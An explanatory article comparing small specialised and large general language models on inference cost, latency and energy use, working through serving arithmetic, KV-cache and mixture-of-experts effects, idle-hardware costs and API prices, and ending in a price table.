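# Small specialised models versus large general models in production: inference cost, latency and energy use

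## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a program that continues text. Its size is the number of parameters it has, which are the numerical values set during training, and ranges from well under a billion to trillions. A company that wants to use a language model, say to sort incoming mail or extract figures from invoices, has two broad options. It can rent a large general model, which handles almost any request, through an API (an interface for sending requests to another company's servers). Or it can run a much smaller model, usually after training it further on examples of the specific job. The argument for the smaller model is that, where the two are equally accurate, it answers faster, uses less energy and needs less hardware.

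Task-trained models came first. After Google released BERT in 2018, engineers would typically take that model, which had at most 340 million parameters, and fine-tune it, or train it further on labelled examples of a single task. BERT labelled a text or marked a passage in it, but did not write prose. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, could attempt many tasks from an instruction and a few examples in its input, with no further training, so companies came to send all kinds of work to one general model. Interest in small models revived in 2025. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported in March that IBM, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all recently released small models, partly in response to the cost of training and running large ones. In June, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group at the chip maker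 NVIDIA, argued that small models should take over most of the work inside agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a task in many steps and calls other software. By October, a survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), was presenting small models as the default for most agents and large ones as the fallback for hard cases.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a parcel arrived broken, and the shop's software uses a model to choose which department should reply. The software sends the model a prompt containing the instructions, the list of departments and the customer's message. The server splits this text into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. In the first phase, prefill, the processor, normally a graphics processor (GPU), handles all the prompt's tokens at once. It stores intermediate results for each token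 in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In the next phase, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model's parameters and another read of the cache.

Latency, the time a user waits, has two parts that match these phases. Time to first token covers any queue and the prefill, and each later token adds a short delay during decode. A reply that only names a department is complete almost as soon as its first token arrives, while decode takes up nearly all of the wait for a reply of several hundred words.

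Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active, meaning that they are used to compute any one token. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* applies this to a 500-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters, which takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion, or 10^14, operations. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, would need about a tenth of a second at its peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second. No GPU runs at its peak in practice, so Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 10% of the peak rate, which raises the time to about one second. Utilisation is low during decode because the processor spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Operators raise it by serving requests in a batch, so that each fetch can be used for all of them. Utilisation also drops whenever no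 requests come in.

An answer that takes one second on an H100 rated at 700 watts uses about 0.2 watt-hours. With Epoch AI's figure of up to 1,500 watts per GPU, which includes the server and the data centre's overhead, the same answer uses about 0.4 watt-hours. The two figures use different measurement boundaries, which is part of why published figures for energy per query differ more than tenfold, according to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025). Many studies use a narrow boundary. *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the change in the GPU's own energy counter over a query, which leaves out loading the model and everything else in the server. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) also covers only the GPU, which by its account takes 50–70% of a data centre's power. It counts energy per token only once the batch is full, so its results describe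 a busy server. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) cites an industry average of 1.56 watts drawn by the whole data centre for every watt that reaches the computing equipment. This multiplier cancels out when comparing two models in the same data centre, but not when one of them runs on a desktop machine elsewhere.

The unit used to measure energy matters as well as the boundary. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) shows, with measurements on two kinds of NVIDIA GPU, that longer outputs can lower the energy per token, because they spread fixed energy use over more tokens, while raising the energy of the whole request.

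### Size, training and the form of the answer

The phrase "small specialised model" combines three properties that can vary separately: the model's size, whether it was trained for one task, and whether it outputs a label or generated text. There is no agreed size limit, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) records cut-offs from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters. A workable test is whether the model runs on one ordinary graphics card or device, which usually means it has fewer than about 10 billion parameters. *Small Language Models (SLMs) Can Still Pack a Punch* (Subramanian, Elango and Gungor, 2025) has examples of most combinations of size and specialisation. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, at 3.8 billion parameters, is small and general, while BloombergGPT is large and specialised in finance. FLAME, a model for spreadsheet formulas with only 60 million parameters, is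 both small and specialised, and it beat far larger models in six of ten settings.

Small size, task-specific training and short outputs save resources in different ways. A smaller model lowers the cost per token because it performs fewer operations and fetches fewer parameters, and it may let one GPU do the work of several. A 7-billion-parameter model needs as many operations per token after fine-tuning as before, but fine-tuning can make a small model accurate enough for a company to use it instead of a larger one. It can also shorten the prompt, because instructions that a general model needs on every call can go into the training data instead. Answering with a label reduces decode to a few tokens. This could save considerable energy if decode uses three to five times as much energy per token as prefill, as *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) hypothesises. But a large general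 model can also answer with a label, so anyone who compares a small classifier with a chatbot that writes paragraphs is attributing to model size a saving that comes from the shorter output.

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these factors in a working home-automation system. The system makes five kinds of model call. Three return a label or a short structured command, one writes a plan and one writes Python code. The researchers ran nine off-the-shelf models on 280 cases, from one with 0.8 billion parameters up to Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet 5. On four kinds of call, the best all-round local model showed no statistically significant difference from Sonnet 5 or the smaller hosted Claude Haiku 4.5. On code it scored 80%, against 100% for Sonnet 5 and 94% for Haiku 4.5. Nobody had trained the local models for home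 automation, so task training explains none of these results. The form of the output doesn't explain all of the gap on code, because a plan is also generated text. The researchers attribute the weaker code results to an unfamiliar programming interface.

The local model, Gemma4 26B, is a mixture of experts with about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters active, so it needs about as much computation as a small model but as much memory as a larger one. The best model below 12 billion parameters got 78.6% of all cases right, compared with 95.4% for Sonnet 5. The most expensive kind of call had a short output but a prompt that listed every device in the building. That prompt averaged 28,122 tokens, and these calls accounted for 81% of the spending on hosted models.

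### The claim as an argument

Laid out in steps, the claim runs as follows:

1. On some task, a small model trained for it is as accurate as a large general model.
2. The small model needs less computation and memory for each token.
3. It does not need so many extra tokens, attempts or idle hours that these eat up the difference.
4. So it finishes the same work sooner, with less energy and on less hardware.

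The claim depends mostly on its premise of matched accuracy. Without it, the claim is only that a worse service can be cheaper, which no one disputes. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a new processor, asserts the premise for jobs that are "narrow, repetitive and well defined", such as sorting messages into fixed categories. Matched accuracy means that two models score the same on a given task within a stated margin. A test that finds no significant difference does not establish this, particularly if the test is small. One of the five comparisons by Kasnesis and colleagues had only 28 cases. In another, with 116 cases, Gemma4 26B and Sonnet 5 disagreed on five, and Sonnet 5 was right on all five.

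Failed attempts can cancel out the energy a smaller model saves per call. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) gives the example of a task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in 36% of attempts, and one at 99% completes it in 82%. If the weaker model uses a tenth of the energy per call, it uses about a quarter of the energy per completed task. At 60 steps, it uses more energy per completed task than the stronger model.

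A company can also lose money on idle hardware. If it rents by the token, it pays nothing when it has no requests, whereas its own server still draws power. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) puts the share of energy that does no useful work at about 70% for an H100 server in use 30% of the time, but the paper's power figures, 5,600 watts when busy and 2,500 watts when idle, imply about half.

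Long outputs can also erase a small model's cost advantage. Belcak and colleagues suggest that a small model can reach the desired reliability by reasoning at greater length before it answers. It may well do so, but if it costs a tenth as much per token as a large model and writes ten times as many tokens, the two cost the same per answer.

### The position of Belcak and colleagues

Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough there to serve one user's agent; every other model is large. They don't define it by parameter count because any fixed number would go out of date as hardware improves, but they say that in 2025 they would count most models below 10 billion parameters as small.

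"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" argues that small models are powerful enough for the language work in agents, suit it better than large models, and are "necessarily more economical" for the vast majority of it. As evidence that they are powerful enough, the paper cites published results such as those of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model that matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and code while running about 15 times faster. It argues that small models suit agents better because an agent's prompts use only a narrow range of a model's abilities, and the surrounding code expects one strict output format, which a model can learn through fine-tuning. The agent's own logs also supply training data, and as a rule of thumb 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to fine-tune a small model. Where an agent needs open conversation or general reasoning,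 the paper proposes keeping a large model and calling it sparingly.

The paper rejects the objection that large models will always understand language better. It partly concedes the objection that centralised serving makes large models cheap, calling the economics "highly case-specific" and the question unsettled. This concession fits poorly with the claim that small models are "necessarily" more economical.

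To show how far replacement could go, they estimated the share of model calls that specialised small models could handle reliably in three open-source agent systems. Their estimates were 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these figures on reading what each system uses its model for and report no runs with a small model in place, so the percentages are best treated as hypotheses. Kasnesis and colleagues did make such a swap, in live use of their home-automation system. With only planning and code on the hosted model, the system got 39 of 43 requests right for $0.70, counting local computing as free. It got the same number right with every call hosted, but that cost $2.47. With everything local, it got 35 right.

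### What the 10-to-30 figure rests on

Belcak and colleagues state that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and arithmetic than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. The comparison does not include price. This is the paper's most widely repeated figure, and both *Exstill* and *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) cite the group for it. However, the group took no measurements to obtain it. In a talk published as Arize's *NVIDIA’s Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, Belcak calls the paper a position piece that gathers observations and evidence. NVIDIA promised to publish critiques, but by January 2026 it had posted only one letter, which did not discuss the figure.

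The paper cites four sources for the range. The first, a survey by Subramanian and colleagues at Amazon, contains no ratio of serving costs. Its closest finding is about ability: some small models perform like models with 10 to 100 times their parameters, judged on each model's most favourable benchmark. Microsoft's *Explore AI models* (2024), a web page for business customers, has no cost ratio either. It puts small models at "millions to tens of millions" of parameters, at least a hundred times fewer than 7 billion on any ordinary reading, yet gives the much larger Phi-3 as an example. Invisible's *Small language models vs. large language models*, a vendor's page, does compare costs. In March 2026 it listed $0.09 for a request to GPT-4 and $0.0004 for one to Mistral 7B. That factor of 225 is a ratio of prices, and OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size. The only one of the four that could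 contain the range is therefore a July 2024 web article by Sourabh Mehta, and its title mentions only energy.

Dividing the parameter counts gives nearly the same numbers without any experiment. A model with 70 billion parameters has 10 times as many as one with 7 billion, and a model with 175 billion has 25 times as many. At two operations per parameter per token, the 7-billion model therefore does 10 to 25 times less arithmetic, provided that both models use all their parameters for every token and write answers of the same length. The savings in latency and energy can't be calculated this way because they also depend on how quickly the processor can fetch parameters from memory, how many requests share each fetch, and how many GPUs the large model occupies.

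## Models of serving cost for a single token

A short calculation that accounts for memory speed, batch size and the number of GPUs gives upper limits on performance. Real servers fall short of these limits, but the limits still show when a small model's advantage is larger or smaller than the ratio of parameter counts.

### The two limits on decode speed

For each token, a GPU does about two operations per active parameter. It also has to read those parameters, or weights, from its main memory, because its on-chip memory holds only tens of megabytes. Requests in a batch share each read, but each request needs its own arithmetic. The GPU can read and compute at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a token takes.

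Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. Suppose it has N parameters of p bytes each, and the GPU reads B bytes and performs C operations per second. A decode step that adds one token to each of b requests then takes:

time per step = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, builds a model of serving costs on this formula. While the batch is small, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. Adding a request then leaves the step time unchanged, so total output rises at no extra cost. Once the arithmetic takes longer, each added request lengthens the step for everyone, and total output stops rising. The two times are equal at:

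critical batch = p × C / (2 × B)

N cancels out because the time to read the weights and the time to compute with them both grow in proportion to model size. The batch size at which computation becomes the limit therefore depends on the processor and the number format, and is the same for small and large dense models.

NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and a reading speed of 3.35 terabytes per second. It also lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that rate requires half of the weights to be zero in a fixed pattern. Erdil uses the rate for ordinary models, which is about 2,000 trillion. With one byte per parameter, the critical batch is 2,000 / (2 × 3.35), or about 300 requests. It is also about 300 with 16-bit parameters, because there are twice as many bytes to read and the rate of arithmetic is halved.

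Prefill handles a whole prompt at once, so a prompt of more than about 300 tokens reaches the arithmetic limit even when processed alone. Erdil estimates that decoding with a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 17% of an H100's arithmetic capacity and expects prefill to use at least 50%. At those rates, input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens, which matches OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in 2024. For a task with a long prompt and a one-word answer, such as sorting mail, the cost ratio between two dense models is therefore close to the ratio of their parameter counts.

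### Eight billion against 70 billion parameters

Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters take up 8 and 70 GB when their weights are stored in 8 bits, so each fits on one H100. The card can read 3,350 GB per second from memory, which is enough to read the smaller model's weights 3,350 / 8 = 419 times a second and the larger model's 48 times. With a single request, each read yields one token, so the smaller model can generate tokens 8.75 times as fast, the same as the ratio of the parameter counts.

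When a GPU serves many requests, their KV caches also take up memory, and the GPU must read all of them at every step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions that determine the cache's size. The small model has 32 layers and the large one has 80. In both, each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each a list of 128 numbers, for a total of 2,048 numbers. At one byte per number, a request that holds 2,000 tokens needs 131 megabytes (MB) in the small model and 328 MB in the large one. The table shows the results of filling all the memory with such requests.

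| | 8B on one card | 70B on one card | 70B on two cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory left for caches | 72 GB | 10 GB | 90 GB |
| Cache per request | 131 MB | 328 MB | 328 MB |
| Requests per card | 549 | 30 | 137 |
| Tokens per second per card | about 23,000 | about 1,260 | about 5,740 |

In all three arrangements, a step reads the full 80 GB on each card, which takes 24 milliseconds. Each user therefore gets about 42 tokens a second from either model, and the small model's only advantage is that each card serves more users. Its batch of 549 is above the critical 300, but memory bandwidth is still the limit because the caches add so much data to read, while the arithmetic takes only about 4 milliseconds.

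The small model yields about 18 times as many tokens per card as the large model when the large model runs on one card, about 4 times as many when it runs on two, and about 2.5 times as many when it runs on eight. On one card, the large model's weights leave 10 GB for caches, against 72 GB for the small model, and each of the large model's caches is 2.5 times as large, so the ratio is 7.2 × 2.5 = 18. A second card adds 80 GB of memory but no more weights to store, so the large model has 45 GB per card for caches and the ratio falls to 1.6 × 2.5 = 4.

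The caches differ less in size than the parameter counts because a cache grows with the number of layers but not with their width. The 70-billion-parameter model has 2.5 times as many layers as the 8-billion one, and each layer is twice as wide. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the weights in a layer, since the weight matrices grow in both directions. The cache per layer stays the same because Meta kept eight keys and eight values per layer at every size. This design, grouped-query attention, lets several attention heads (the units that look up earlier tokens) share one key and value. Without it, the large model's cache would be five times the size of the small one's, instead of 2.5 times.

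The ratio also depends on request length. If each request holds fewer than about 370 tokens and the large model has at least two cards, enough requests fit in memory that arithmetic becomes the limit for both models, and the ratio returns to 8.75.

The calculation leaves out the time that cards spend exchanging results. Including it would raise the ratio somewhat for arrangements with several cards. Even without it, the ratio for the same two models on the same kind of card ranges from 2.5 to 18, depending on the arrangement. Only the arrangement that leaves the large model barely enough memory reaches the range of 10 to 30 that Belcak and colleagues gave for a similar pair.

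### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large general models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many versions of the feed-forward network, which holds most of the weights. These versions are called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. All the experts have to stay in memory because, as *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) explains, the router can't predict which ones the next token will need. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, compares a dense model with 14 billion parameters to a mixture that has 30 billion and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The mixture needs just over a fifth of the arithmetic per token but about twice as much memory.

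A GPU has to read more of the model per step as the batch grows, because different tokens use different experts. If each token uses a randomly chosen share s of the experts, Erdil expects a batch of b requests to use a share of 1 − (1 − s)^b. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, so s is 1/32. By this formula, one request uses 3% of the experts, 32 requests use 64%, and 100 requests use 96%, so with batches of 100 or more the GPU reads nearly the whole model at each step.

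On an H100 at 8 bits, ignoring the cache, the limits for a lone request are about 1,100 tokens a second for the 30-billion mixture and 240 for the 14-billion dense model. If the mixture uses 8 of 128 experts, as Alibaba's Qwen3 models do, it reads more data per step than the dense model from about ten requests on. In large batches it reads nearly 30 GB per step, against 14 GB for the dense model. The mixture also needs a batch of about 3,000 before arithmetic becomes its limit, because each token uses only a tenth of the weights. Its total output overtakes the dense model's at about 640 requests. The mixture therefore suits a single user or a very busy service, but does worse than the dense model in between.

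Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), of the chip maker AMD, conclude in *The qs Inequality* that mixtures of experts are at a disadvantage under realistic serving conditions. They compare a mixture with a dense model of equal quality, which they assume has q times the mixture's active parameters. Only a share s of the batch uses any given expert, so fewer requests share each read of its weights. The mixture therefore reads 1/(q × s) times as many feed-forward weights per token as the dense model. For DeepSeek-V3, with q set to 5, that is 6.4 times as many. The unused experts also take memory from the KV cache, which further reduces the batch size.

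In calculations for 64 GPUs, the dense equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 produces 2.1 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 itself at a context of 1,000 tokens, because DeepSeek-V3 has to send tokens between GPUs to reach the right experts. The dense model produces 5.3 times as many at a context of 16,000 tokens, where memory matters more, and 4.5 times as many at 128,000.

These factors are calculated rather than measured, and they depend heavily on q. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena derive q from two 2022 comparisons of mixtures with 350 million and 1.3 billion active parameters. They estimate that dense models would have needed 5.3 and 3.7 times as many parameters as were active in the mixtures to predict text equally well. They then apply a factor of 5 to much larger and newer models. Their formula multiplies DeepSeek-V3's total parameters by s and q, which gives a dense equivalent of about 105 billion,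 whereas five times its 37 billion active parameters would be 185 billion. The paper names no dense model of either size that matches DeepSeek-V3.

A large general model may need little more arithmetic per token than a small dense one, or even less. The small model still needs less memory, so it can run on one card with modest traffic, whereas a large mixture-of-experts model needs many cards and many simultaneous requests to justify their cost. According to *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, a mixture-of-experts model is expected to help less on personal devices, where memory is scarce, and may even cost more than a dense model with as many active parameters.

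### Erdil's model of cost and speed

An operator can speed up a single request by splitting each weight matrix among several GPUs, so that each reads only its part. Llama 3 70B can then exceed the 48 tokens a second of a single card. But the GPUs have to combine their partial results after each matrix multiplication, and they wait while the data travel. In its simple version, Erdil's model adds this wait to the formula for one card:

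time per step = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√G − 1) + (time on one card) / G

Here G is the number of GPUs, and 4 is the number of exchanges per layer. As G rises, the second term shrinks and the first grows, so adding GPUs beyond some number makes the model slower. Erdil estimates that, with 16-bit weights, Llama 3 8B can generate at most 966 tokens a second, on 11 H100s, and Llama 3 70B at most 234, on 26. At these limits, the small model is only about 4 times faster.

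For large models, the minimum time per token is roughly proportional to layers^(2/3) × parameters^(1/3). In dense models of the usual proportions, the number of layers grows with about the fourth root of the parameter count, so the minimum time grows with about the square root of the parameter count. By this rule of thumb, a model with a hundredth of the parameters has a minimum time per token about a tenth as long.

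Erdil's full model adds the KV cache, mixtures of experts, the limited capacity of the links between GPUs, and other ways of dividing the work. Erdil assumes that GPUs sustain 70% of their peak arithmetic speed and 75% of their peak memory speed, an H100 rents for $2 an hour, and operators choose the best batch size and number of GPUs. Cost includes only the rental of GPUs while they are working, not idle hours or staff. For each language model, the result is a curve of the lowest cost per token at each speed.

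Erdil picks one point on each curve by assuming that customers pay more for faster tokens. On that assumption, Llama 3 70B costs $0.27 per million tokens at 107 tokens a second, on 7 GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 5.8 times as many parameters, costs 4.9 times as much, $1.31, at 61 tokens a second on 8 GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 at 116 tokens a second, but needs 54 GPUs and a batch of 247 requests. It is cheaper and faster than Llama 3.1 405B, but this doesn't contradict Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, whose dense equivalent is about a quarter of the size of that Llama model. These cost and speed figures all assume 8-bit weights and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

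Erdil checks the predictions against figures for API providers published in 2024 by the comparison service Artificial Analysis. The fastest provider on NVIDIA hardware, Fireworks, delivered about 400 tokens a second at $0.20 per million tokens for Llama 3 8B, and about 150 at $0.90 for Llama 3 70B. The larger model has 8.75 times as many parameters, but its customers paid 4.5 times as much per token and waited 2.7 times as long. Scaling from the smaller model's speed, the square-root rule predicts 135 tokens a second for the larger one. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, and the rule gives 4, 11 and 33.

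The full model fits the data less easily. Even with 8-bit weights, the leading provider of Llama 3 70B was faster for its price than was possible under the model. Speculative decoding would explain the difference, but Erdil infers from this mismatch that the provider used it. Erdil also chose the strength of customers' preference for speed to match the observed services (the value is about 3 in the text but 4 in the caption to the results). The paper's statement that its predictions involve no fitting is therefore fair for the limits on speed, but not for the prices and speeds of particular services.

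With long contexts, reading the cache can cost more for a small model than for a large one. At 100,000 tokens of context, Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, has to read 36 GB of cache for each new token. A larger batch doesn't spread this cost, because every request has its own cache. Erdil calculates that the reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token of context, a sixth of Mistral's 360, so the reading costs about $1. Llama 3 8B needs 131 kilobytes at the same 16-bit precision, which by the same method comes to about $2.20, although DeepSeek-V3 has over 80 times as many parameters. But the compression requires extra arithmetic, which can limit DeepSeek-V3's speed from about 10,000 tokens of context, so its full cost is higher than the cost of reading the cache.

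### From time and power to watt-hours

*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula by Oviedo and colleagues for energy per token, which divides the server's power by the tokens produced per second and multiplies the result by the data centre's overhead. The table applies this method to the two Llama 3 models, using Epoch AI's upper figure of 1,500 watts per H100, which includes overhead.

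| Decode only | Tokens per second per card | Joules per token | Watt-hours per 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, one request | 419 | 3.6 | 0.50 |
| 70B, one request | 48 | 31 | 4.4 |
| 8B, memory full | 23,000 | 0.065 | 0.009 |
| 70B on two cards, memory full | 5,740 | 0.26 | 0.036 |

Filling the batch cuts the small model's energy per token by a factor of 55, while the two models differ by a factor of only 4 to 9. Serving one request at a time, the small model uses about 14 times as much energy per token as the large model with a full batch. The single-request figures are somewhat too high because a GPU that mostly waits for memory draws less than full power, but its power falls by far less than a factor of 14, so the small model still uses more energy per token in this comparison.

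Power also varies with the model. On a single A100, an older NVIDIA card, *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that energy use was almost proportional to parameter count, because larger models both drew more power and ran longer. *WattGPU* (2026) uses public data to predict power and time per token for GPU and model combinations it has no measurements of. In the hardest case, the median error for time per token was 24.9%. In one example, a card rated at only 72 watts looks like the most economical choice for a lightly used Llama 3.1 8B, but its predicted time per token exceeds the 25-millisecond limit.

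Another approach adds up the energy of each operation and each bit fetched from memory. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* uses values of 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and 11.68 per bit for an H100. At these values, fetching one 16-bit parameter takes 187 picojoules, and the two operations that use it together take about 1. The arithmetic would use as much energy as the fetching if about 180 requests shared each read of the weights.

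The paper counts six operations per parameter, the usual figure for training, which includes a second pass to adjust the parameters. This triples the estimated energy for arithmetic. The paper then tunes several other factors to published measurements and compares its estimates with measurements from the same source. For requests with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the errors range from 5% to 27%.

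Errors of that size matter more when they go in opposite directions for small and large models. The method overestimates the energy use of an 8-billion-parameter model by 27% and underestimates that of a 70-billion-parameter model by 5%, so it predicts that the larger model uses 14 times as much energy as the smaller one, while the measured ratio is 19. It also predicts the same energy use for models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, although the measured values differ by 30%.

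Counting the work a GPU does seems to be easier than assigning energy to it. *TokenJoule* (2026) predicts the bytes a GPU moves and the operations it performs, and compares these predictions with the GPU's hardware counters. Over 151 runs of dense and mixture-of-experts models with 0.36 to 30 billion parameters, the mean error was 3.3% on the A100 and 6.6% on the H100. These errors are for the counts alone, before the method assigns energy to them.

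Pizzini Cavagna, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SweetSpot*, ask how energy depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. In prefill, every token of the prompt attends to the others, so part of the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. In decode, each new token attends to the prompt and to all the output before it. Summed over the whole answer, this gives one term that grows with prompt length times answer length and another that grows with the square of the answer's length. Adding the costs that rise in step with each length, and a fixed cost, they arrive at:

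energy = k1 × out + k2 × in² + k3 × in × out + k4 × in + k5 × out² + k6

The constants k1 to k6 come from measurements. Dividing by the number of output tokens gives the energy per token, which has a minimum. A longer answer spreads the cost of the prompt over more tokens, but its later tokens have more context to attend to. The minimum lies at:

out = √((k2 × in² + k4 × in + k6) / k5)

Tests of 13 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on an H100 GPU used prompts and answers of 64 to 4,096 tokens. Energy per token was lowest with 64-token prompts and answers of 128 to 256 tokens. The best combination of prompt and answer lengths was on average 33 times as efficient as the worst, which had the longest prompt and the shortest answer. The formula's mean error was 1.79%, compared with 31% to 130% for four simpler formulas.

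That low error mainly shows that the formula has the right shape, since it fits 49 combinations of lengths with six constants. It is weak evidence of accuracy on new models, because the constants are fitted to each model separately. A company therefore can't use SweetSpot to compare a small model with a large one unless it has already measured both. The formula also has no term for batch size. When Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cut the maximum batch for Llama 3.2 1B from 1,024 to 64, the model's peak efficiency fell from 121 to 49 tokens per joule.

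The SIMPLE law, by much the same group, removes the separate fits by including each model's dimensions:

energy = k1 × width² × layers × in + k2 × cache width × layers × (in × out + out²/2) + (k3 + k4 × width × layers) × out

Here the cache width is the model's width times the ratio of key/value heads to attention heads. With a single set of constants for the same 13 models, the mean error was 12%, less than a third of the error of earlier formulas that also need no separate fit. From Llama 3 8B to 70B, the law's prefill term becomes ten times as large, the cache term 2.5 times and the last term at most five times. This step goes well beyond the model sizes in the data, and the last term probably grows too slowly, because the operation count behind it rises with the square of the width but the final formula uses only the width.

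The difference between the terms matters for agents, whose prompts are long. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite a rise in median prompt length from about 1,000 tokens to 68,000 as agents have spread. By their formula, an agent's request uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Reusing the cache of a prompt's repeated opening removes 93% of the prefill energy, but the request still uses 4.8 times as much energy as an ordinary one, and reading the cache accounts for 86% of that. Among models built like Llama 3, a small model saves least on reading the cache, a factor of 2.5 by this formula. Small models could therefore save much less energy in agents with long, repetitive prompts than the parameter counts suggest.

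Both formulas cover only the GPU. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) tested whether GPU energy readings can predict the energy use of the whole machine. For 12 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mean errors ranged from 28% to 44%. In three of the four model families, the error was largest for the smallest model.

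## Idle hardware, development costs and the price of renting

The calculations so far cover only the time a card spends processing requests. A company that serves its own model also pays for the card when it is idle, and for the people who build and maintain the model.

### What a token costs on a company's own card

The cost of a self-served token is the hourly price of the hardware divided by the tokens it produces in that hour:

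cost per token = hourly price / (3,600 × peak tokens per second × utilisation)

A card that costs $3 an hour and can produce 2,000 tokens a second would produce 7.2 million tokens an hour at full utilisation, at a cost of $0.42 per million. At 5% utilisation it would produce 360,000 tokens an hour, at $8.33 per million. The $3 is realistic for an H100. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Electricity makes up only a small part of the rental price.

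Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the effect by sending requests to Llama 3.1 8B at seven rates. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens, and the model ran on an H100 that cost $6.98 an hour on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | 99% of requests get a first token within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.08 seconds |
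| 25 | $0.37 | 0.26 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.99 seconds |
| 200 | $0.31 | 7.4 seconds |

At one request a second, the card produced about 4% of its peak output. The lowest cost comes with a queue of several seconds, which few interactive products could accept. If 99% of first tokens must arrive within 0.3 seconds, Patil puts the highest acceptable load at 25 requests a second. This is slightly too high, because the card's peak of 6,238 tokens a second is enough for only 24.4 requests a second, so a queue would slowly build up at 25. The tests may not have shown this because each measured only 500 requests, or about 20 seconds of traffic at that rate.

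When hardware is nearly idle, a model's size affects its cost only through the number of cards it needs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, also cost $7.60 at one request a second, because the traffic determined how many tokens the card produced. Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, cost twice as much, but only because it ran on two cards. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the cost of using language models in security operations, counts hardware the same way, multiplying the cards needed to hold one copy of the model by the copies needed for the traffic. If Llama 3 8B runs on one card and Llama 3 70B on two, the smaller model costs half as much at low traffic, even though it could produce several times as many tokens per card.

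### What APIs charge

In late 2026, the most expensive general models from Anthropic and OpenAI cost 80 times as much per token as the same companies' cheapest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), a developer who tracks API prices on a blog, records the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and $0.10 and $0.50 for the small models GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember. The table adds prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and from two price trackers, CostHawk's *Google pricing catalog* and modelcompare.dev (2026). Its last column shows the cost of 1,000 requests of the size Patil used.

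| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $14.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon (from 1 December) | $4 / $20 | $7.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $3.58 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | $2.69 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Muse Ember | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.18 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.068 / $0.225 | $0.09 |
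| Gemma 3 4B | $0.04 / $0.08 | $0.04 |

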